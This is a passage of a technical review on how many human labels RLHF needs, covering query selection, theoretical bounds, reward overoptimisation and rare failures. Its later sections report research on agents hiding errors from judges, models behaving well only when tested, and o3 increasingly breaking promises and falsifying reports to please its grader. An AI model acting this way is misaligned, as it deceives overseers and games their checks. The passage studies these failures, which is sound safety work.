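They started with a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters that had learned from example answers but not from comparisons. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and collected one label per prompt. They measured success by the win rate, which is the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's, on 1,000 new prompts. They compared four training schemes:

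- Offline training collects all the labels on the starting model's answers, then trains a reward model, then trains the chatbot.
- Periodic training does this in rounds of 25,600 labels. After each round it trains both models again from the beginning on all the labels so far, and the new chatbot writes the answers for the next round.
- Online training adjusts both models slightly after every 64 labels.
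- Information-directed exploration is online training that also chooses which two answers to compare.

Online training of this kind tended to improve the chatbot for a while and then collapse. The chatbot learns from a signal of p − ½, where p is the predicted probability that an answer beats the one it is paired with. If p is 0.7, the better answer gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2, so the chatbot becomes more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a nudge of 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15.

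They don't explain why this works. A likely reason is that making an answer less probable doesn't determine what the chatbot will write instead, which may be nonsense after many such changes, whereas the nudge favours answers the chatbot already gives. Going back to an earlier version or training more slowly also dealt with the collapse, but produced worse chatbots.

To choose good questions, the program needs an estimate of where the reward model is uncertain. Training a hundred separate reward models of this size would take far too much computation, so Asghari and colleagues trained one and gave it a hundred extra output sections, or heads. Each extra head adds together the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. Where there are plenty of labels, the second network learns to cancel out the first, so the heads agree. The heads disagree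 where labels are scarce, because the random parts remain. The extra heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters. They are used only to measure uncertainty, and a separate head supplies the reward for training the chatbot.

For each prompt, the chatbot writes 16 answers, which can form 120 pairs. The program requests feedback on the pair for which the heads' predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most for "positive" and "Neutral".

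Choosing comparisons by how much the reward models disagreed helped the 2017 agents little, but they had only three reward models. A hundred heads probably measure uncertainty better than three models. It may also help that all 16 answers come from the current chatbot, since Hu and colleagues found in work on robots that the useful questions are about current behaviour.

For each label, the chatbot writes 32 answers, 16 to the labelled prompt and 16 to another prompt. The judge sees only two of them. The chatbot learns from that pair and from answers that the reward model rates especially high or low.

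Switching from offline training to information-directed exploration cut the number of labels needed from over 200,000 to under 20,000. Reported savings from earlier methods of choosing questions for language models were two- to fivefold. The larger saving is relative to offline training, which was the weakest of the four schemes. A developer that already collects labels in batches from its latest model, as Meta did, is closer to the periodic scheme and would reduce its labels by less than a factor of ten.

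The judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It imitated human inconsistency to some extent by choosing at random according to its predicted probabilities. But it didn't reproduce the mistakes people make when they get tired or misread an answer, and it was always available. The same model also determined the final win rates, so a chatbot that had learned to exploit its quirks would have scored well.

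Updating after every 64 labels would be awkward with human labellers, because the first 20,000 labels would require over 300 updates, each of which has to wait for people's answers. Ziegler and colleagues tried something similar in 2019, retraining the reward model 19 times as labels came in. This improved the summaries, but a fault in any part of the system stopped everything, and the model sometimes learned from a person's bad labels before the researchers noticed the problem. They recommended collecting labels in large batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues did so.

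### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels with their method would do as much as a billion with offline training. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rates of both methods to curves of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate would be 50%, and b controls how quickly the curve approaches 100%.

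The gain grows because the two curves have different values of b. Between the measured result and the prediction, the number of labels rises by a factor of 50 for exploration (from 20,000 to 1 million) and by a factor of 5,000 for offline training (from 200,000 to 1 billion). Since 5,000 is about 50 to the power of 2.2, the prediction implies that b is, and remains, roughly 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training.

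The experiment had 200,000 prompts with one label for each, so it can't have gone beyond 200,000 labels. The prediction extends to at least five times that many for exploration and 5,000 times as many for offline training. It also assumes that both curves would eventually reach 100%. If exploration levelled off at a win rate of 90%, offline training would need far fewer than a billion labels to match it.

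The tenfold gain is therefore much better supported than the thousandfold one. It also matters more in practice, because nobody was going to collect a billion comparisons, which would cost $1.3 billion at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 each.

### Asking people only about the hard cases

Another way to reduce human labelling is to have a language model label the easy cases and people label the hard ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o label every pair of answers in a data set, then trained a reward model on these labels. A label is probably right if the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o chose much higher than the other one, and probably wrong if it scores that answer much lower. The program automatically reverses the labels that are probably wrong. People judge the doubtful pairs in the range of score differences where GPT-4o makes the most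 mistakes.

The next reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the GPT-4o labels that look most reliable. The process then repeats, with people judging another batch each time.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's assistant data and on the Reddit summaries from 2020. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with the reference labels on new pairs, and how often an AI judge preferred the final language model to one trained only to imitate good answers.

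| | Assistant data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| Agreement, GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Agreement, with targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

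Targeted labelling did slightly better than labelling everything. But 6% of the assistant data is still nearly 10,000 labels, and 7% of the summaries is about 6,500. Both totals are in the same range as those from 2019.

As well as choosing the right pairs, the method had to give human labels extra weight and leave out unreliable AI labels. Xu and colleagues tested this on the assistant data with a weaker model in place of GPT-4o. After five rounds, agreement was 87.7% with the full method and 75.8% without these two steps, almost the same as with no human labels. The few corrections had little effect alongside the mistakes that remained. This may explain why Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing human and AI labels without targeting. With a budget of $13,000, almost all their mixtures did worse than the better of the two kinds used alone.

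The weak point of *RLTHF* is its reference labels. Instead of collecting new human labels, the experiment took them from existing data, after a reward model had reversed 25% of the assistant labels and 20% of the summary labels. Xu and colleagues did this because the original labels contain many errors, and language models trained on the reversed labels did perform better. But it means that the "human" labels came partly from a reward model, which should make them easier for another reward model to learn. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that human errors get mixed up with the hard cases, which are the ones their method selects for human labelling. Real labellers would probably help less than these results suggest.

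### What developers pay for now

Leading developers now rarely publish label counts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that most of them still depend heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback but reveal little about how they use it. According to Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, one of the people in charge of training Meta's models said around the release of Llama 3.1 in 2024 he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and none on human-written examples.

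Spending gives some idea of the scale. Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data and evaluate models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

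Much of this money now pays for detailed grading criteria instead of quick comparisons. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature article, follows a writer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They made up questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what makes an answer good. Each task took several hours. AI companies have paid billions of dollars in total for such criteria, because a financial analysis or an advertisement has no objective test of quality.

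Writing a list of criteria takes far longer than making a comparison, but a language model can reuse the list to score new answers.

The total amount of human work seems to have grown enormously. At a minute each, Meta's million comparisons in 2023 would have taken about 17,000 hours. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, enough to pay for about nine million hours of work in six months at $45 an hour, the lowest rate in the advertisement that the writer answered.

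## What theory says about the smallest number of queries

The label counts so far are those that particular methods used. For simplified problems, researchers can also prove at least how many labels any method needs (a lower bound) and how many are enough (an upper bound).

### Counting the possible answers

A comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can produce at most 2^k different sequences of answers. If any of M reward functions could be the right one, a program needs a different sequence for each to tell them all apart, so it needs at least log₂ M comparisons. For a million candidates, the minimum is 20, because 2^20 is just over a million. Twenty comparisons are enough only if each one splits the remaining candidates in half.

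Mistakes raise the number, because a less reliable answer carries less information.

| Wrong answers | Most bits per answer | Comparisons for a million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 40% | 0.029 | about 690 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | about 2,800 |

Between the last two rows, the judge's accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, and the number of comparisons quadruples. For unreliable judges, the number grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the judge's accuracy minus 50%.

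Reward functions usually have adjustable weights. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, such as a robot's speed and height, and each weight has 1,024 possible values. There are then 2^100 possible reward functions, but the lower bound is only 100 comparisons. A few hundred answers can't determine all the weights in a neural network. But the agent doesn't need the exact function, because many different settings of the weights lead to a good backflip.

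Choosing the questions well also reduces the number needed. There are about 2^525 ways to rank 100 items, so a full ranking takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, never needs more than 573. Comparing random pairs takes about 26,000 comparisons on average, because only a direct comparison can settle the order of two neighbours in the ranking, and all 99 neighbouring pairs have to come up by chance. In general, ranking K items takes on the order of K log K well-chosen comparisons or K² log K random ones, according to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). But to choose comparisons well, the program has to receive each answer before it asks the next question, and the answers have to be reliable and consistent with one another.

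### Exploring first and asking later

An agent also has to find out how its environment works, which counting leaves out. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved an upper bound for the whole problem. Their judge looks at one action in one situation and calls it good or bad, which also gives at most one bit. The algorithm has four steps:

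1. The agent explores without any reward from the task. It earns a bonus for trying actions whose results it knows little about, and it records everything.
2. The program chooses questions from the recordings. It looks for the action on which two reward functions could still disagree most, even though they nearly agree on every action already on the list. It adds that action to the list and repeats the search.
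3. A person answers all the questions.
4. The program fits a reward function to the answers and uses the recordings to plan a policy, without further practice.

The person can answer all the questions in one sitting, because the choice of questions doesn't depend on earlier answers. The 2017 agents did badly when they received all their labels at the start, but this agent has already explored every kind of situation that matters, so it encounters no new kinds that matter after the person has finished.

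Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm asks at most H × dim_R²/Δ² questions. H is the number of steps in an episode, and it appears because the algorithm learns a separate reward function for each step. Δ is again how much more accurate the judge is than a coin toss.

The other quantity, dim_R, measures how complicated the reward function could be. It depends mainly on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest list of cases in which no case's reward can be predicted from the rewards of the cases before it. A shopper who knows the total price of three different baskets of apples, pears and plums can usually work out the price of any other basket, so the dimension is about three. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the dimension is about d.

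With 20 steps, ten features and a judge who is right 80% of the time, the formula gives 20 × 100/0.09, or about 22,000 questions, ignoring constants. The bound is more useful for showing what the number of questions depends on than for planning a project. In Kong and Yang's small simulations, the agent came within 0.02 of the best possible return after only about 70 questions, or about 200 when the questions were not specially chosen.

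### Why more accuracy can cost no more questions

The formula does not include the required accuracy, ε, which is how far the agent's return may fall short of the best possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms need to observe the reward at least on the order of D²/ε² times, where D is the complexity of the reward function or of the environment, whichever is greater. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many observations. With Kong and Yang's algorithm, a smaller ε requires more practice, still growing as 1/ε², but no more questions. Paul Christiano wanted semi-supervised reinforcement learning to work this way.

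It works because it assumes that every reward is either 0 or 1 and that the judge's answers are never close to 50–50. If the judge calls a good action good 80% of the time, any estimate of that percentage above 50% rounds to the correct reward of 1. Once every estimate is on the correct side of 50%, the reward function has no errors, so further questions can't improve it.

Kong and Yang also analysed a weaker assumption, in which some cases may be close to 50–50 as long as they are rare. The formula then includes the accuracy again. Even in the most favourable version, the bound on the number of questions grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 16, compared with four for ordinary reinforcement learning.

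The number of questions also grows as rewards become finer. The proof extends to rewards with several evenly spaced levels, such as bad, average and good, if the judge's average answer stays at least Δ away from the boundaries between levels. But with steps of 0.1, the average answer can't be more than 0.05 from a boundary, so 1/Δ² is at least 400, compared with at least 4 for good-or-bad rewards. If a task needs rewards accurate to within ε, the steps have to shrink with ε, and the number of questions again grows as 1/ε².

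### Trading questions for mistakes

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) studies agents that learn from comparisons of whole runs and whose mistakes count while they learn. In each round, the agent makes one run with its latest policy and one with the previous policy. It then draws pairs of reward models that fit the answers so far, and requests a comparison only if the models differ by more than a threshold on how much better one run is than the other. Raising the threshold reduces the number of comparisons requested but increases regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy.

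Over T rounds, the regret grows as T^(1−β) and the number of questions as T^(2β), where β can be anything from 0 to ½. The table applies these rates to a million rounds, ignoring all other factors.

| Questions | Total regret | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

In every row, the number of questions is 1 divided by the square of the average regret. An average regret of 0.01 takes about 10,000 questions however long training lasts, and a regret ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate on every problem.

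The ignored factors can be enormous. With the Bradley–Terry formula, Wu and Sun's bound on the number of questions contains the square of a number that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. For ten steps with a reward of up to 1 per step, that number is about 22,000, and its square is nearly 500 million. The bound grows this fast because a judge will almost certainly prefer a run that is far better than another, so the answer gives little information about how much better it is.

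An agent can do better if the best option always beats the second best by at least some gap g. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm requests a comparison only while more than one option could still be the best. Its bound on the number of queries grows as d²/g², where d is the eluder dimension, and stays nearly the same however long the agent runs. But the bound also grows with the cube of the number of options. For a chatbot, every possible answer is an option, so the bound is too large to be useful.

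In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) removed the number of options from the bound, but assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the program is given the gap in advance. They also built a practical version for language models. It used 32,000 labels instead of 62,000 and averaged 59.0 on six standard tests, compared with 58.7 for training on all the labels. This is weak support for the theory, because the proof doesn't cover the practical version and much of the benefit came from pseudo-labels. Without them, the method used about 40,000 labels and averaged 58.5.

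Chatbot answers are often about equally good, so it is unrealistic to assume a fixed gap between the best two. Without that assumption, Sekhari and colleagues' bound on the number of questions includes the square of the number of rounds in which the best two options are nearly tied. Ignoring other factors, a thousand such rounds in a million raise the bound to a million, which is no better than asking in every round.

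Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking about near-ties. If the program estimates that answer A is better than answer B by 2 points, give or take 1.5, the whole range favours A. If the estimate is 0.2, give or take 0.5, either answer could be better, so the second pair is the better one to ask about even though its estimate is more precise. This suits their goal of predicting the preferred answer in every pair. But an agent choosing between two nearly equal answers loses little by picking the wrong one, so it could often skip the question.

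### The assumptions that fail in practice

Nearly all these results assume that the true reward function belongs to the class the program searches. A small class, such as weighted sums of a few features, keeps the number of questions low but probably doesn't contain the true function. A class of large neural networks comes much closer to containing it, but makes the bounds useless. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves that even a single ReLU, the basic unit of many networks, has an eluder dimension that grows exponentially with its number of inputs. With 20 inputs, it can be at least 10 billion at modest precision. The theory does not yet explain why real networks learn from a few hundred comparisons.

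In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) studied a class between these extremes. They assumed that the rewards and the environment vary smoothly, and used kernels, which are formulas for how similar two situations are. Their method doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the agent gets a comparison in every round, but they proved that the agent's average regret eventually falls towards zero.

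The guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. If five numbers describe the situation and the action, and the functions can be differentiated twice, halving the bound on average regret takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons. With 50 numbers, that factor has about 140 digits. For Wu and Sun's weighted sums, the factor is four. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible.

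Even a large network can't correct for a wrong assumption about how people choose between clips. The proofs also assume that human mistakes are random. Kong and Yang's program may query the judge about the same action many times, and the proof assumes that each answer is independent, so that the mistakes average out. A person who has misunderstood the action will probably give the same wrong answer again. That answer isn't a mistake under the proof's definition of the true reward, which is whatever the judge says more than half the time.

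*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers judges with a lasting bias. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds, each judge's chance of preferring one run to another is always off by one percentage point. Ignoring constants, random error adds about 50 to the regret with four judges and about 10 with a hundred. The bias can add about 100 in both cases, and no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. An algorithm that treats the answers as unbiased can have a regret of about 10,000, as much as if it had learned nothing.

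Kong and Yang's agent has to explore before anyone has told it what is bad. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot could break itself or injure someone, and a software agent could delete files. Kong and Yang also give a version that learns from existing recordings instead of exploring. The bound on the number of questions stays the same, but the agent can do well only if the recordings include enough of the situations that the best policy would reach.

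## Where training on few evaluations goes wrong

An agent trained on few labels gets nearly all its rewards from a model's predictions of human judgements. Collecting more labels, or choosing them better, makes some of the resulting failures less likely but does little to prevent others, such as those caused by a mistake that all the judges share.

### Moving to where the reward model is wrong

Training increases the predicted reward. This can happen because the agent behaves better or because it has found behaviour that the reward model overrates, like the endless rallies in Pong. To measure the combined effect, Gao and colleagues optimised a language model against small reward models trained on labels from a large reward model instead of from people. They scored the language model's answers with the large reward model and treated that score as the true reward. The predicted reward kept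 rising, but the true reward rose for a while and then fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. When the language model wrote n answers and the reward model picked the best, the true reward followed the curve

R = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how quickly the true reward improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve peaks at d = 2.5, which is about 6 nats, and the gain falls to zero by d = 5, or 25 nats. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning the curve was R = d(α − β ln d), which rises and falls more slowly.

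Reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher true rewards and smaller declines, although α and β didn't change with the number of labels in any simple way.

Random error can explain only part of this. If a reward model's errors vary as much as the true quality of the answers, and both follow bell curves, the true reward grows half as fast as the predicted one but never falls. For it to fall, the errors must get worse as the answers become less like those people judged. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length. The language model then keeps writing longer answers past the point where length helps.

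Testing the reward model on new comparisons may not reveal the problem. Suppose it scores 999 of every 1,000 answers from the original model correctly, but gives the highest score to the other one, which is useless. It would seem almost perfect in a test on typical answers. But if the original model writes 1,000 answers and the reward model picks the best, there is a 63% chance that it picks a useless one. Reinforcement learning could make the model write only useless answers at a divergence from the original model of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is less than Ziegler and colleagues allowed for one of their writing tasks.

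Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough test error guarantees a good policy, but how low it must be depends on which behaviour the test data cover. For any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data sets on which a reward model can have an error that low and still produce a bad policy. A penalty for moving away from the original policy doesn't remove the problem in general.

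*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a similar mismatch in practice. It compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test, with how much language models improved when trained against them. The correlation was negative, so language models tended to improve less when trained against reward models with higher test scores. Accuracy on examples from the training data predicted improvement much better.

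The usual remedy is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances the policy moves in each round add up. Under those assumptions, splitting the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the final true reward. Going from one round to three adds about 1.1βd, and going from three to nine adds the same amount again.

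*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested iterated RLHF with simulated labels. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the decline began to level off after three rounds and never reached zero. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it limited how much the policy could improve.

Which behaviour people see in each round also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) recommends comparing the agent's latest behaviour with that of a trusted reference policy, so that people see whatever the current reward function has encouraged. Its proof that this keeps regret low assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that either policy could still be the best one given the answers so far.

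The other reply is to limit how far the policy moves. Aouad and colleagues worked out how the limit should depend on the number of labels. Their upper bound on the improvement is

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of judged answers that are relevant to a new prompt. The second term comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can't do better than choose the best of those. The table assumes that p is 1%.

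| Comparisons | Divergence beyond which the bound stops rising | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.6 nats | 3.0σ |
| 50,000 | 6.9 nats | 3.7σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ |

So ten times as many labels justify moving only about 2.3 nats further. The 1% is a guess, and p would be hard to measure for a real chatbot. The bound also assumes that people compare answers chosen without knowledge of their quality, so it doesn't cover fresh labels on an improving policy.

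Limiting divergence doesn't improve the reward model. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty for divergence, training stopped at a shorter distance, but the true reward at any given distance was no higher. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. A developer also needs new human judgements to find where the true reward peaks, because the predicted reward keeps rising past that point.

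### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that a small sample will probably contain none. If an agent fails in a fraction p of its episodes, the chance that n randomly chosen episodes include no failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). For a 95% chance of including at least one failure, n must be about 3/p. The table shows how much human time this takes with four-second choices and with hour-long expert judgements, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

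| Failure rate | Labels needed | At 4 seconds each | At 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 20 minutes | 300 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 33 hours | 15 working years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1.7 working years | 1,500 working years |

By the same rule, if people label 5,000 random episodes and find no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,700. The agent could still fail about 600 times in a million episodes.

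Even three million labels may not be enough to identify a failure that occurs once in a million episodes if the judges make mistakes. If they wrongly report a failure in 5% of ordinary episodes, they will raise 150,000 false alarms alongside about three real failures. Training on average reward also does little to discourage such rare failures, because a 1-point penalty for each one lowers the average by only 0.000001.

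Query selection can help if a program can pick out suspicious episodes. Suppose it flags one episode in a thousand and catches 90% of the failures that occur once in a million episodes. Failures then make up about 1 in 1,100 flagged episodes, and people need to label only about 3,300 of those. But nobody can check the 90% figure without a collection of known failures, and the program may miss the kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

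Whether rare failures matter depends on how much harm one decision can do. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only average performance over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. In a low-stakes situation, people don't have to foresee every difficult case, because if the world changes and the agent starts making mistakes, they can label the new cases and retrain it before the losses add up.

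His formal version considers T decisions. One decision can change the outcome by at most ρ, and k decisions pass before the agent can learn from the results. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an agent that does what people want, at most on the order of ρk√T. With a million decisions, ρ = 1 and k = 10, this is about 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. If slow judgements raise k to 1,000, the permitted loss is 1 per decision, which is already the most a decision can lose, so the bound guarantees nothing. Slow oversight can therefore turn a low-stakes situation into a high-stakes one, because corrections arrive too late.

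Christiano argues that this goal is reachable because the total loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions, and online learning algorithms keep that sum small. The proof works for simple (convex) problems but not for neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for them. He also stresses that an AI system can be unsafe even when the stakes of each decision are low. If people can't understand what the system is doing, things can get worse through thousands of small steps, none of them alarming.

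In a high-stakes situation, one decision can do lasting damage, so good average performance is not enough. If a single mistake can lose as much as a million ordinary decisions are worth, the bound above, again with a million decisions and k = 10, permits a loss ten thousand times larger than everything at stake. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), Ziegler said that a very intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions. Such a system has to be right every time, or almost every time.

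Christiano's earlier essay *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) is about events so bad that even one is unacceptable, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. His main idea is that people can judge situations that have never happened. Before the car goes on a real road, a program could search possible situations for one in which the car causes a catastrophe. A human judge would confirm it, the car would train on it with a reward of −1, and the search would start again. A competent learner would need only a limited number of these examples, but there are far too many possible situations to search them all.

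Adversarial training replaces the complete search with a second agent, rewarded for creating situations in which the first one fails. Labels then go to likely failures instead of random episodes. However, the adversary can miss failures, and Christiano thought the approach had serious problems and wouldn't work alone. The judge also has to recognise a catastrophe when it sees one. For a powerful system, he thought this would take a team of people and AI systems more capable than the system in training.

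An agent might also recognise adversarial training and behave well until it is over. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour even when such behaviour is too rare for adversarial training to find. A deceptive model would sometimes mistake a test for deployment, so its probability of catastrophic behaviour would be higher than a harmless model's. A good enough estimate could distinguish the two even if nobody had ever seen the deceptive model make that mistake.

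### Judges who see only part of what happened

The reward model learns the mistakes that judges make consistently. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed one common cause of these mistakes, which is that the judge doesn't see everything the agent did. For instance, someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages it used.

In one example, an agent installs software and the judge reads only the log. The agent can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried, so the judge has to guess which happened.

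Suppose a working installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6 and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid an error, and so values the log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
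| Tries and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Hiding errors looks best to the judge by a wide margin, so training on the judge's comparisons teaches the agent to hide them. Collecting more comparisons only gives a more precise estimate of the −0.6. Choosing questions on which reward models disagree doesn't help either, because models trained on the same judge's answers will tend to score empty logs similarly. With these numbers, hiding errors stops looking best only when the judge thinks an empty log is more than 83% likely to conceal a failure. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this task, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

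They call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent increases the judge's overestimate of its work. A judge who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real value to prove it did well. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can print a long log that the judge would rather not read. If the judge tends to assume that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print the log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

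They proved that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with the truly best policy. The proof assumes that each situation always looks the same to the judge. It also assumes unlimited comparisons from a judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so a shortage of labels doesn't cause the fault.

One remedy is to model what the judge believes. If the program is told that the judge puts a 10% chance on a hidden error, it can infer the true values from the judge's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases in which ordinary training had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The method can't always work, because different reward functions may lead to the same choices. A successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent was hiding errors,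 so the judge's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that places an enormous value on succeeding while hiding errors would fit every choice. In practice, nobody knows a judge's beliefs precisely either.

A more dependable remedy is to give judges full information in some cases. Lang and colleagues mention mixing quick judgements based on partial information with thorough ones based on everything. The correction used in semi-supervised reinforcement learning shows how this could work. The quick judgement replaces the predictor, and a thorough investigation of a random 1% of episodes replaces the label. A hidden error still scores −0.6 if it isn't investigated, but −0.6 − 5.4/0.01 = −540.6 if it is. The average is −6, the true value. A few thorough investigations can therefore correct a bias that more quick judgements would not remove, provided the investigations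 uncover the error.

We can learn little about this kind of failure from experiments with synthetic labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

### Learning to please the grader

An agent may also learn to aim for the grader's approval. During training, this agent can behave exactly like one that aims to do what its developers want, because the grader mostly rewards what they want. The difference appears only when the grader would reward something else.

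*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style the grader prefers in its documents, the model is following the grader.

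Telling the model directly what the grader wants would have been easier, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. The documents also have to contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's. Otherwise, a model that tries to help users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right target on most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership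 and a made-up European law changed comparatively little.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could finish only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
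|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. In a separate experiment, training the model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 points.

The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. On some sets of tasks, the increase was small or uncertain. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways, although this would more easily distort the size of a gap than its growth from one stage to the next. The study used an automatic grader rather than scarce human labels, so it shows what reinforcement learning can teach a model about graders in general.

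Semi-supervised reinforcement learning depends on the agent not being able to tell which episodes someone will label. If a reward-seeking agent can always tell, it may earn perfect labels in those episodes and take shortcuts in the rest. Labelling 10% of episodes instead of 1% would not reveal the shortcuts, because the agent would still avoid them in every labelled episode.

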